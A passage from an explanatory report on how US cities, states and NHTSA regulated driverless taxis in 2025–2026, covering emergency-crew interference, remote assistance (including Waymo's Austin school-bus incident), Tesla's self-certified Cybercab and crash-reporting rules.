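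Companies reply that different rules in each city would make a regional service unworkable. A taxi from central San Francisco to the airport passes through several other municipalities, any of which could set its own fleet limit, test or closing time. A small city could in effect block a route between two larger ones. Few cities could employ engineers to judge driving software, and a city council might refuse a safe service to protect local taxi drivers.

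These objections are stronger against local approval of the software than against local control of streets. Cities already set parking rules, reserve lanes for buses and close roads, and driverless cars must follow those rules. A 2024 bill that would have given California's cities more control did not pass. The state has instead given local emergency officials a narrow power to order driverless cars away from an area.

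### When an officer gives an order to an empty car

An officer directing traffic has legal authority over drivers, who can understand a raised hand or a shout. The officer has the same authority over an empty car but may be unable to make it stop or move. If the software does not recognise a gesture, the officer can speak to one of the company's remote employees through the car's loudspeaker or by telephone, or get in and drive the car away. Eight minutes after the San Francisco crash, a Cruise employee in Arizona began talking to the emergency crews through the car, and the crews asked for it to stay where it was.

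Penalising driverless taxis for traffic offences was harder still. San Francisco's police policy states that the normal procedure for traffic tickets does not work without a driver, according to the Czech news site Centrum.cz, although an officer can leave a parking ticket on the windscreen. AutoSpies reported that in September 2025 an officer in nearby San Bruno saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket.

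Shortly after 2 a.m. on 1 March 2026, a shooting in Austin, Texas, killed three people and injured 15, according to the FBI. Centrum.cz reports that an empty Waymo on Nueces Street blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene, forcing it to take another route. A police officer got into the car and parked it in a garage. Between 2:10 and 2:30, firefighters reported up to five more Waymos blocking the emergency corridor nearby. Anyone suing over such a delay would have to prove that it made an injury worse, which is difficult when a patient is already badly hurt.

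A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 left about 130,000 customers without electricity and put traffic lights out over much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for confirmation to a remote employee. Waymo said afterwards that a surge in these requests had delayed the replies. Cars stood still at junctions, and the company suspended its service that evening. Stopping to wait for confirmation is cautious for one car, but hundreds of cars doing so at once can block streets that emergency crews need.

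On 8 July 2026 NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, warned the industry of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and summoned developers to meetings by the end of the month. In late May, according to local media, a Waymo in Dallas had partly blocked fire engines heading to a burning apartment building.

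Morrison's letter named no companies or incidents, so it does not show how often such interference happens, or whether human drivers get in the way less often. Driverless taxis have fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, but crash statistics leave out cases where a car blocks an ambulance without hitting it. An opinion article on Streetsblog therefore argues that federal standards should specify when a person with legitimate authority can override a car, limit what remote employees may do, and require their actions to be recorded.

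### California's notices of noncompliance

California's legislature addressed the ticketing problem in Assembly Bill 1777, which became law in 2024. Assembly member Phil Ting's original bill would have required police to cite the manufacturer for a driverless car's offences. Mission Local reported that he removed this requirement in August 2024 after consulting the state's courts administration and the highway patrol. Critics complained that the law still treated companies more leniently than human drivers.

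Since 1 July 2026 police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance instead. The recipient is the manufacturer, which in California includes a company that fits its driving system to another firm's car, as Waymo does. If an officer sees an empty taxi run a red light, the procedure is as follows:

1. The officer records the alleged offence, the time and place, and the licence plate, and confirms that the software was driving.
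2. If the officer has stopped the car, the notice goes with its registration and insurance papers, or to a company employee who comes to the scene. Otherwise the officer sends copies to the company and the DMV within 72 hours.
3. The company must report the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer has marked it as urgent because the car's driving seemed dangerous.
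4. The DMV can demand camera footage, sensor data, the software's steering and braking commands, and recordings of the traffic stop.

The notice carries no fine. Under the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), it also creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company may contest it. The Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting (2024) argued that with enough such reports the DMV could track safety and adjust permits. According to The Washington Times (2026), the DMV told the press it would investigate each notice and could restrict, suspend or revoke a permit if the company did not correct the problem.

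An ordinary traffic fine would have little effect on a company with thousands of cars, but with a smaller fleet or shorter hours it would lose revenue every day. The notice could therefore be stronger than a ticket, but only if the DMV acts on it. A human driver who runs a red light normally has to pay whether or not a state agency sees a pattern.

The DMV can also impose more precise sanctions than it used against Cruise. It can reduce the number of cars, bar them from particular areas or types of road, shorten their hours, or require a person aboard. It must normally give 30 days' notice, but can act at once if the cars pose an imminent hazard or the company has misrepresented safety information. An immediate order stays in force while the company waits for a hearing.

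These rules would give the DMV a better chance of learning about a crash like the one on Market Street. Companies must give it their full federal crash reports, and they can lose their permit for giving misleading information or answering late. The department can also start an inquiry after a credible report from a city or a member of the public. But the compulsory recorder only has to store data from the 30 seconds before a collision, and the Cruise car dragged the woman after the collision, so the department would still have to know to ask for the later footage.

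### Thirty seconds to answer, two minutes to give an order

The same law lets emergency officials give orders to a company directly. A remote employee who knows the car's situation must answer an emergency telephone line within 30 seconds, and officials beside a car must be able to reach someone just as fast through its voice link. These employees must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Because the law joins these abilities with "or", a company might argue that one is enough, even if it is only the ability to immobilise the car, which would not help an ambulance stuck behind it.

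Police and firefighters must also have access to the manual controls of any car that has them, and the company must train them to use those controls. Such training is useful outside California too. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on a website for police officers, links to footage of an officer in Nashville moving a Waymo that was blocking traffic.

An official can clear an area by sending the company an emergency geofencing message that sets the zone and how long cars must stay out. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the zone. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that a company whose cars violate the order may face restrictions or suspension.

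The company must issue its instruction within two minutes, but the law sets no deadline for the last car to leave. At 25 mph, a car covers 0.8 miles (1.3 km) in two minutes, so one near the edge of the area could still drive in. In a case like Austin's, an order at 2:05 could have kept away most cars that would have arrived after 2:10, but it would have come too late for an ambulance already blocked. A city must also register its interest beforehand, and the company then has 30 business days to explain how to send the messages.

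San Francisco had more trouble with Waymo's cars within days of the new rules taking effect. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, reported that traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during power cuts had drawn public scrutiny. On 28 July Mayor Daniel Lurie, who had enthusiastically supported the city's technology companies, backed a bill in Congress to tighten control of driverless cars, especially around emergency crews. The geofencing power might not cover a holiday crowd, because the law defines an emergency as a sudden and unexpected event.

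### State authorisation in Texas

Texas has barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017, so Austin's formal powers over them are even weaker than San Francisco's. The state required no special permit until Senate Bill 2807 took effect in September 2025. The implementing rules followed in February 2026, and since 28 May every company that runs automated vehicles commercially has needed an active state authorisation, according to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

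Automated commercial vehicles in Texas must be able to obey state traffic law, carry a recording device and reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails, according to Fox 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026). Companies also give the state plans that tell emergency crews how to deal with their vehicles. The Texas Department of Public Safety's web page *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 18 such plans from 16 companies.

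In Texas, the vehicle's owner or the holder of the authorisation is responsible for traffic offences while the software is driving, according to Centrum.cz. An officer who sees an empty car run a red light can therefore hold someone responsible, which California's notice allows only indirectly. Texas can also amend, restrict, suspend or revoke the authorisation, according to ABC13's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

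The requirement's first clear result was better information. On the day it took effect, state records showed 577 registered Waymo vehicles and 42 Tesla robotaxis, the first official count of Tesla's Texas fleet (Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026)). The state also opened an online process for public complaints about serious safety concerns, announced on 2 June in Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026).

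Local records can understate problems with driverless taxis. ABC13 reported that Houston had no public dashboard of incidents, while Austin's showed only one collision with an automated vehicle so far in 2026. That figure excludes incidents without a collision, such as the blocked ambulance.

### A fleet cap for the District of Columbia

The District of Columbia is not part of a state, so its council can decide questions that California and Texas do not let their cities decide, although Congress can overturn its laws. Current law allows tests only with a safety driver behind the wheel. In November 2026 Councilmember Charles Allen released a revised bill that would permit driverless tests first and then a limited passenger service by 2028, according to Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*.

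The bill would cap automated vehicles at 800 across all companies, more than the 619 that Waymo and Tesla together had registered in all of Texas in May. Allen wants to avoid a repeat of Uber and Lyft, which entered the market before the District had rules for them. The bill also contains accessibility requirements, protections for people hurt in crashes, and a right to organise for rideshare drivers and for workers who maintain driverless fleets. Unions still fear that drivers will lose their jobs to driverless taxis.

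A cap limits congestion and the number of cars that can stall at once in a power cut, and the city can enforce it without understanding the software. But it treats a company whose cars obey the police the same as one whose cars do not. Somebody also has to decide how rival companies share the 800 places. California's power to restrict one company's fleet after repeated violations is more targeted, but it depends on the DMV getting accurate reports. Federal law could override parts of either approach.

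## Remote helpers and driverless cars, 2026

Companies that run driverless cars employ people to help the cars remotely. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's helpers could not keep up. Its cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

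### Answering a question or driving the car

In remote assistance, a person gives a driverless vehicle information or advice, but the software still controls steering and braking. In remote driving, a person outside the vehicle does some or all of the driving in real time. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that the state matched its legal definitions of the two jobs to SAE International's after the industry commented on the state's draft.

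If a lorry blocks a Waymo taxi's lane, the car can send a request for help, and an available agent looks at the scene and suggests a path round the lorry. The software checks the path against what the car's sensors detect and follows it, waits or refuses. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that agents respond to requests and do not watch any car continuously. Germany's technical supervisor has a similar role, approving manoeuvres without steering.

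In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies what their remote staff may do. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, does not let anyone drive them remotely, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). The table combines the companies' replies with figures from *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey). The delay in the table is the time a signal takes to travel one way between car and helper.

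| Company | Most that remote staff may do | Where they work | Reported one-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a manoeuvre | Michigan | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Suggest or approve a path | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 ms |
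| Tesla | Drive at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Advise; in rare cases, prompt a stopped car to creep at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | United States | 333 ms at worst |

Tesla permits the most remote control. Its letter to Markey describes remote driving as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for emergency crews or Tesla's field staff. An employee can take control only if the car is moving at no more than 2 mph and the software grants access, and may then drive at up to 10 mph. This could help an ambulance crew stuck behind a stalled taxi, but it also means that an employee's mistake can directly affect how the car moves.

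Waymo's creeping tool is for a car that has stopped in a lane of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at fixed steering angles. Waymo does not count this as remote driving, although the agent decides when the car moves. As of February 2026, the company had not used the tool outside training.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report based partly on video, describes the sequence of events.

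An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars in the next lane then passed the bus. The Waymo sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car overtook the Waymo and passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, followed by the car behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

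In Austin, the software had correctly stopped, but it then acted on a remote helper's wrong answer. Five weeks later, Waymo told Markey in a letter that the software can reject its helpers' suggestions. The Austin error is consistent with that claim, because the software is better placed to reject some kinds of advice than others. Waymo gave the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because its sensors showed that a cyclist was about to enter it. In Austin, the software needed help interpreting the signals, so it had much weaker grounds for rejecting the answer.

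A simple calculation shows how a sensible-looking design could produce this result. Let $p$ be the probability the software gives to active signals before it asks, and $e$ the chance that the agent answers wrongly. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

$$P(\text{active}\mid\text{“No”}) = \frac{p\,e}{p\,e+(1-p)(1-e)}$$

If the software estimates an 80 per cent chance that the signals are active, and agents are wrong once in 100 answers, an agent's answer that the signals are inactive would lower the estimate to about 4 per cent. These values are invented, and Waymo has not published how its software weighs an answer, but they show how one usually reliable person can overturn a correct estimate that the software had rated as fairly likely.

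A 4 per cent chance is still too high when children may be crossing and waiting takes only a minute or so. If the car needed a "No" from two agents, the chance would fall to about 1 in 2,500, provided their errors were independent. But two agents looking at the same unclear image might make the same mistake, so it may be safer for the car to wait until the bus moves off.

The NTSB has not determined why the agent answered "No". A slow connection is unlikely to be the reason, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove past. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January that the inquiry could take 12 to 14 months, and the published findings are still preliminary.

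The other five vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger cars. Waymo told CBS News that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. Waymo's cars had committed at least two dozen, but there are far fewer Waymo cars than human drivers. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's rate is perhaps ten times that of human drivers. Waymo had recalled its software over such incidents in December 2025, and Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported a federal recall query in November 2026.

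### What the seven companies would not disclose

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their helpers intervene. Waymo and May Mobility called the figures confidential, and Tesla left several questions unanswered, citing trade secrets. May Mobility added that companies count interventions differently, so comparisons could mislead. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent now. These percentages do not show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

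Waymo also argued that the number of requests says little about its software, which resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers. Its other figures give a rough upper limit on how much help the cars receive. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for some 3,000 vehicles, which drive more than 4 million miles a week:

$$\frac{70\times 168\times 3{,}600}{4{,}000{,}000} \approx 10.6 \text{ seconds per mile}$$

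Even if every agent were busy every second, a car would get less than 11 seconds of human attention per mile on average, so people cannot secretly be doing most of the driving. But the agent in Austin changed what the car did with one word. It would be more useful to know how often an agent's answer changes a car's behaviour and how often the answer is wrong. Companies could give a regulator those figures in confidence.

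Markey also asked about incidents in which remote assistance had contributed to a crash or near miss. Motional said there had been none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the details as confidential.

### Staff in the Philippines

Waymo's chief safety officer revealed at a Senate hearing on 4 February that some of its agents work in the Philippines. The company said in its letter to Markey that about half do. The agents there must hold a Philippine driving licence, and Waymo trains them in local American road rules. Only American staff handle collisions and deal with the police. None of the other six companies uses overseas helpers.

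Markey, a Democrat, objects that a foreign licence does not prove knowledge of American traffic law, and that distance adds delay and security risks. Carter (2026), a Republican congressman, shares these concerns and asked the transport secretary to investigate foreign-based helpers two weeks after Markey began his inquiry.

The agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin worked in Michigan, so a ban on overseas staff would not have prevented that incident. But one mistake is not enough to tell whether American or overseas agents make more of them. Waymo records every interaction and measures whether its agents' answers are correct, so it could compare its American and Philippine staff on the same types of question.

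### A quarter of a second at 35 mph

A car travelling at 35 mph covers 15.6 metres per second. During the one-way delays that Waymo reports, it travels

$$15.6\times 0.150 \approx 2.3 \text{ metres} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 15.6\times 0.250 \approx 3.9 \text{ metres}$$

A remote driver would face the delay twice, once while the video arrived and again while the command returned, so the car would travel 4.7 or 7.8 metres, not counting the distance it covered while the driver reacted. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The report found no equivalent figure for remote assistance.

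Delay matters much less for a question like the one in Austin, because a stationary car covers no distance while it waits. Waymo says its agents' answers take "a matter of seconds" in total, so most of the wait comes from the person, not the network. The scene can still change in that time. A child walking at 1.5 metres per second moves less than 40 centimetres in a quarter of a second, but 7.5 metres in five seconds, so the software must check the road again before the car moves.

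Delay matters more for Tesla's remote driving. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.1 metres in a quarter of a second, enough to reach someone standing close to the bumper. Tesla says it checks connection quality before accepting commands, but it did not give Markey its average or worst delay.

### The companies' defence

The companies mainly argue that their cars can drive safely without help. If the connection fails, the car should reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Markey replies that this assumes the car can find a safe place to stop without advice. During the San Francisco power cut, some cars waited in junctions, where stopping was a hazard.

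Helpers are also useful after a crash. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica, California, braked but hit a nine-year-old girl who had run out between stopped cars, causing minor injuries. The software braked without remote help, since no remote person could have responded in time. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) records that an agent in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

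An article in the newsletter Changing Lanes argues that remote assistance is neither new nor a scandal. Waymo published an explanation of its system in 2024. Even Markey (2026) wrote to NHTSA that remote helpers are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important safeguard. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme and confirmed that it followed industry best practice. The audit examined training and procedures, but it does not show how often agents answer correctly.

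Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the safety of the car and its helper should be judged together. Waymo's crash record is relevant evidence because it covers driving in which the cars had access to helpers. The company reported that, over their first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. But a crash record does not include violations that cause no crash, such as illegally passing a school bus.

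### Licences, working hours and reporting

California adopted rules for remote drivers and remote assistants in April 2026. Drivers need a permit, while assistants need only a valid driver's licence. The state had first proposed permits for both, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Companies must also train their assistants. The DMV told a legislative committee that a foreign licence counts as valid, so Waymo can keep using its Philippine staff.

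Remote drivers of heavy lorries may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour working period, but California sets no such limit for remote drivers of taxis. Companies set widely different hours for their remote assistants. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

California also requires companies to report when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. This requirement does not cover stops that a remote assistant resolves with advice. The reports will therefore show some of the assistants' failures but not how often the cars need their help.

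A US House bill of May 2026 would require remote staff for driverless lorries to be "physically located within the United States", as quoted in Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). Remote staff who drive the lorries would need a commercial licence, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey announced a separate bill covering remote helpers' location, qualifications, delays and reporting requirements.

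The District of Columbia's revised bill would go further on staffing. Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, reports that a city agency could limit remote operators' hours, require them to hold a driver's licence and set a ratio of operators to vehicles. A ratio based on an ordinary day could still leave too few operators in a power cut, when hundreds of cars send requests for help at once. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents would need about seven minutes to answer 1,000 requests.

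Investigators also need records, because they cannot explain a wrong answer without knowing what the agent saw. All seven companies told Markey that they record remote sessions or log what their staff do, but each decides how much to keep. May Mobility records its agents' screens but does not keep the raw data the car sent them. A rule could require every company to preserve the question, the images and the answer.

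Most of these measures concern who the helper is and how the company manages them. The Austin incident shows that the software also needs to change, so that a car that has correctly stopped for a school bus does not start moving again just because one person says it can. The NTSB can recommend such a change but cannot order it.

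## American regulators and manufacturers that certify themselves, 2025 to 2026

California sets rules for remote helpers and can take away a company's permit to drive. The federal regulator, NHTSA, issues no such permits. It writes vehicle safety standards, and manufacturers certify that their vehicles comply. None of these standards covers how well software must drive. A Waymo taxi is a production car with a steering wheel and pedals, so it can meet every federal standard without NHTSA judging its driving. The same is true of most American driverless taxis and lorries, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

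Cars without pedals are harder to certify under this system because some of the standards describe controls for a human driver. Two companies have put such cars into service. Zoox, which Amazon owns, obtained an exemption from NHTSA, while Tesla certified its Cybercab itself.

### Zoox asks for permission

Zoox first tried self-certification, as Tesla later did. In 2022 it certified that its four-seat car, which has no steering wheel or pedals, met the existing standards. NHTSA doubted this and opened an inquiry. Stocktwits' *US Regulator Grants Exemption For Zoox Vehicles To Be On Road* reports that an inspection in December 2024 found multiple apparent violations. In August 2025 the agency let Zoox run the cars as a demonstration, provided the company withdrew its statements that they met all the standards. Zoox applied the same month for an exemption that would let it charge fares, and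 NHTSA granted it on 30 July 2026.

NHTSA (2026) waived parts of eight standards, including those for brakes, mirrors, lights and windscreen wipers. For the waiver, the law required the car to be at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. If a rule requires a brake pedal, for example, the agency asks whether a car without one stops in as short a distance.

The exemption test does not assess how well the software drives. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes NHTSA's ruling that, when deciding on an exemption, it has "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" from an automated driving system. Cathy Chase, who leads a road safety lobby, objected that the agency was promoting mass deployment without evidence that the cars were safe.

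NHTSA recovered some control through the conditions it attached to Zoox's permission, which Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* lists. Trained remote assistants must be available at all times, the cars may not run in bad weather, and children under eight may not ride alone. Zoox must report every month on events such as lane departures and traffic citations, and tell the agency about major software releases. NHTSA can change or suspend the permission, and can order the whole fleet to stop if it sees an imminent danger. Zoox therefore has to tell NHTSA more about its cars' driving than Waymo does, although whether a car has a brake pedal makes no difference to how its software drives.

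### Tesla certifies itself

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seater without permanently attached pedals, steering wheel or mirrors. The company told NHTSA that the cars met all applicable standards. The agency opened an audit the same day and announced it the next. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the audit covers 1,000 cars, though Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit* estimated that a few dozen were on the road.

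Whether the Cybercab is legal to sell depends largely on which federal standards are "applicable" to it. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers do not apply to a car without one. That argument is fairly strong for the steering wheel. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said in July that federal standards do not require a steering wheel, although they refer to one indirectly (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026).

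The argument is much weaker for the brake pedal. The braking standard states that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control". In a 2016 letter to Google, NHTSA was willing to treat software as the "driver" under several standards, but concluded that it could not remove the foot control requirement by interpretation. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the requirement for cars that only software will drive. That proposal is not final, although the trade publisher J. J. Keller described the change in July as if it had already happened. When NHTSA announced the audit, it said that existing standards remain in force.

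The agency also asked about temporary controls. Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026) reports that Tesla acknowledges in its guide for emergency crews that some Cybercabs have a steering wheel and pedals for testing. If Tesla certified the car with those controls and then removed them, it may have broken a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment.

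| | Zoox | Tesla Cybercab |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Exemption from parts of eight standards | Tesla's own certificate |
| NHTSA's examination | Before commercial service | After commercial service began |
| Limit on numbers | 2,500 a year for two years | None |
| Sale to the public | Forbidden | Tesla plans it |
| Regular reports on driving | Monthly, plus crashes | Crashes only |
| NHTSA's means of stopping the fleet | An order under the exemption | A recall or a court case |

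Tesla probably chose to certify the Cybercab itself largely because an exemption would cap production at 2,500 a year, while its chief executive, Elon Musk, plans to build Cybercabs by the million. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) suggests that Tesla may be betting on Washington changing the rules before the dispute matters. Zoox's dispute lasted about two years, so the bet is commercially reasonable. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, called it "gobsmacking" that Tesla had ignored the exemption process, according to Techdirt's *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (2026). But self-certification is the normal American procedure, as Stan (2026) points out in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. The doubt is over whether Tesla had a sound basis for its certificate.

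### What the audit can do

An audit query is a request for information. It does not accuse the manufacturer of anything, and it does not stop the cars. On 10 September NHTSA added a Special Order, which legally obliged Tesla to answer 21 detailed requests under oath. Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Edges Lower After Regulator Asks If Wheel-Less Cybercab Can Be Driven* gives the penalty for failing to answer fully as up to $27,874 a day, with a cap of about $139 million. For a single continuing violation, the cap is a remote threat:

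$$\frac{139{,}000{,}000}{27{,}874}\approx 4{,}987 \text{ days, or more than 13 years}$$

If NHTSA concludes that the Cybercab violates a standard, the agency can demand a recall and seek civil penalties. Tesla could contest the finding in court, or ask the agency to accept that the violation does not matter for safety. The cars could keep running in the meantime unless a court stopped them. Tesla holds no federal permit that NHTSA could suspend, whereas California's DMV took Cruise's driverless cars off the road in one day by suspending a permit that Cruise needed to operate them.

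The audit could still have a large effect, because the law forbids a manufacturer from issuing a certificate it has reason to know is false or misleading. Sworn answers would also show which standards Tesla decided to disregard and why. After Tesla asked for eight more weeks, NHTSA moved the deadline from 30 September to 30 October. Tesla answered, but its public filing is one sentence marking the entire file as confidential, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026). No finding had followed when Rivers reported on 6 November.

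Time matters because Tesla wants to deliver the first Cybercabs to customers by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026). The owner of a taxi fleet can park all its cars at once, but if NHTSA demanded a recall after private sales had begun, it would also affect individual owners who cannot drive their cars manually.

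### Waymo's school bus recall

Recalls are NHTSA's main remedy for a dangerous fault in a vehicle already on the road, and the legal definition of a defect is broad enough to include software. A traditional recall depends on owners bringing their cars to a workshop. A company that owns its fleet can easily complete a recall by installing new software in every car within days, but completing the recall does not show that the new software works.

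In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because their software could let them pass a stopped school bus after first slowing or stopping. Waymo had finished installing corrected software in November. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, one while a student was crossing the street, and schools in Atlanta recorded six.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency said it did so because most of the incidents occurred after the date of the remedy. In one of them, on 12 January, the car stopped correctly and then drove on because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. Correcting only how the car recognises buses would not have prevented that violation.

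Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, Reuters reported. The lack of citations supports Waymo's claim of improvement, because chance cannot plausibly explain it. Austin's 19 violations came in roughly the first 13 weeks of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. At that rate, the roughly 20 school weeks between April and early November would have produced about 29 more.

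Other explanations remain possible. Someone has to record a violation and decide to issue a citation, so some violations may have gone uncited. Waymo's cars may also have encountered fewer school buses. NHTSA can check both, because the cars record their trips and the agency can ask school districts for video from their buses.

Waymo and NHTSA may both be right. If the remedy of November 2025 failed and a later update succeeded, the cars would be safe around buses today, but Waymo would have declared the problem solved several months too early. NHTSA would then need to know which change had worked and whether another update could undo it. It may not find out soon, judging by its similar inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot recall, which opened in April 2024 and had no listed outcome by October 2026.

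Other software recalls followed in 2026. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended service on motorways after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Zoox recalled its whole fleet of 105 after one car struggled in heavy smoke, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. Unlike a human driver's bad habit, which affects one car, a software fault can affect the whole fleet on the same day, and the company can remove it just as quickly if it has understood the cause.

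### What NHTSA can see

NHTSA's most regular source of information is a standing order of 2021. It obliges companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or driver assistance was in use within 30 seconds of impact. In June 2025 the agency relaxed the order in three ways:

- Companies have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes.
- They need not report a minor crash of a driverless car that causes less than $1,000 of damage.
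- They need not report a crash with driver assistance merely because a vehicle needed towing.

The longer deadline gives a company time to establish the facts, so the first report may be more accurate, but it also delays NHTSA's inquiries. Cruise's written report on the San Francisco crash left out the dragging of the injured woman. With four more days, Cruise might have filed a complete report, or it might have filed the same incomplete report later. Dropping reports of very small crashes, such as scraped bumpers, does little harm and saves investigators time. It is more harmful to drop reports of tow-aways, because a car that needs towing may have hit something at speed.

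The order also depends on companies reporting on time. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA wrote to Tesla that it had found numerous reports submitted several months or more after the crashes they described. Tesla had attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had corrected.

Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the description of a crash as confidential, so the public sees less than the agency does. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* describes the Cybercab's first eight reported crashes. Four happened in the Austin taxi service at 5 mph or less, without injuries. The other four involved test cars with a human driver. In one, the Cybercab hit another car at 53 mph in Philadelphia, and two of the four caused minor injuries. Tesla withheld the descriptions of these four crashes. UA.News' *Tesla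 Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* notes that the public therefore cannot tell who was at fault or what the software did.

Two other omissions matter even for the regulator. The order does not require companies to report when a car blocks an ambulance or passes a school bus without a collision, or how far their cars drive. Nobody can calculate a crash rate without the mileage, so outsiders depend on whatever distances companies choose to publish.

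NHTSA also has fewer people to study what it receives. Reuters reported in 2025 that the agency's staff would fall from 772 to 555 as employees accepted offers to leave. According to press reports, layoffs that February had already removed about three of the seven or so people in its office for automated vehicles. The FAA was also short of specialists when it approved the 737 MAX. But Boeing's delegates at least made their findings on the FAA's behalf before the aircraft flew passengers, while a car manufacturer that certifies itself acts only for itself.

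A small agency can still regulate well if it asks for the right facts. NHTSA can find out how often cars pass school buses without reading millions of lines of code, but it needs staff who can tell whether a company has counted correctly and whether its answers leave anything out.

### Judging companies by their crash rates

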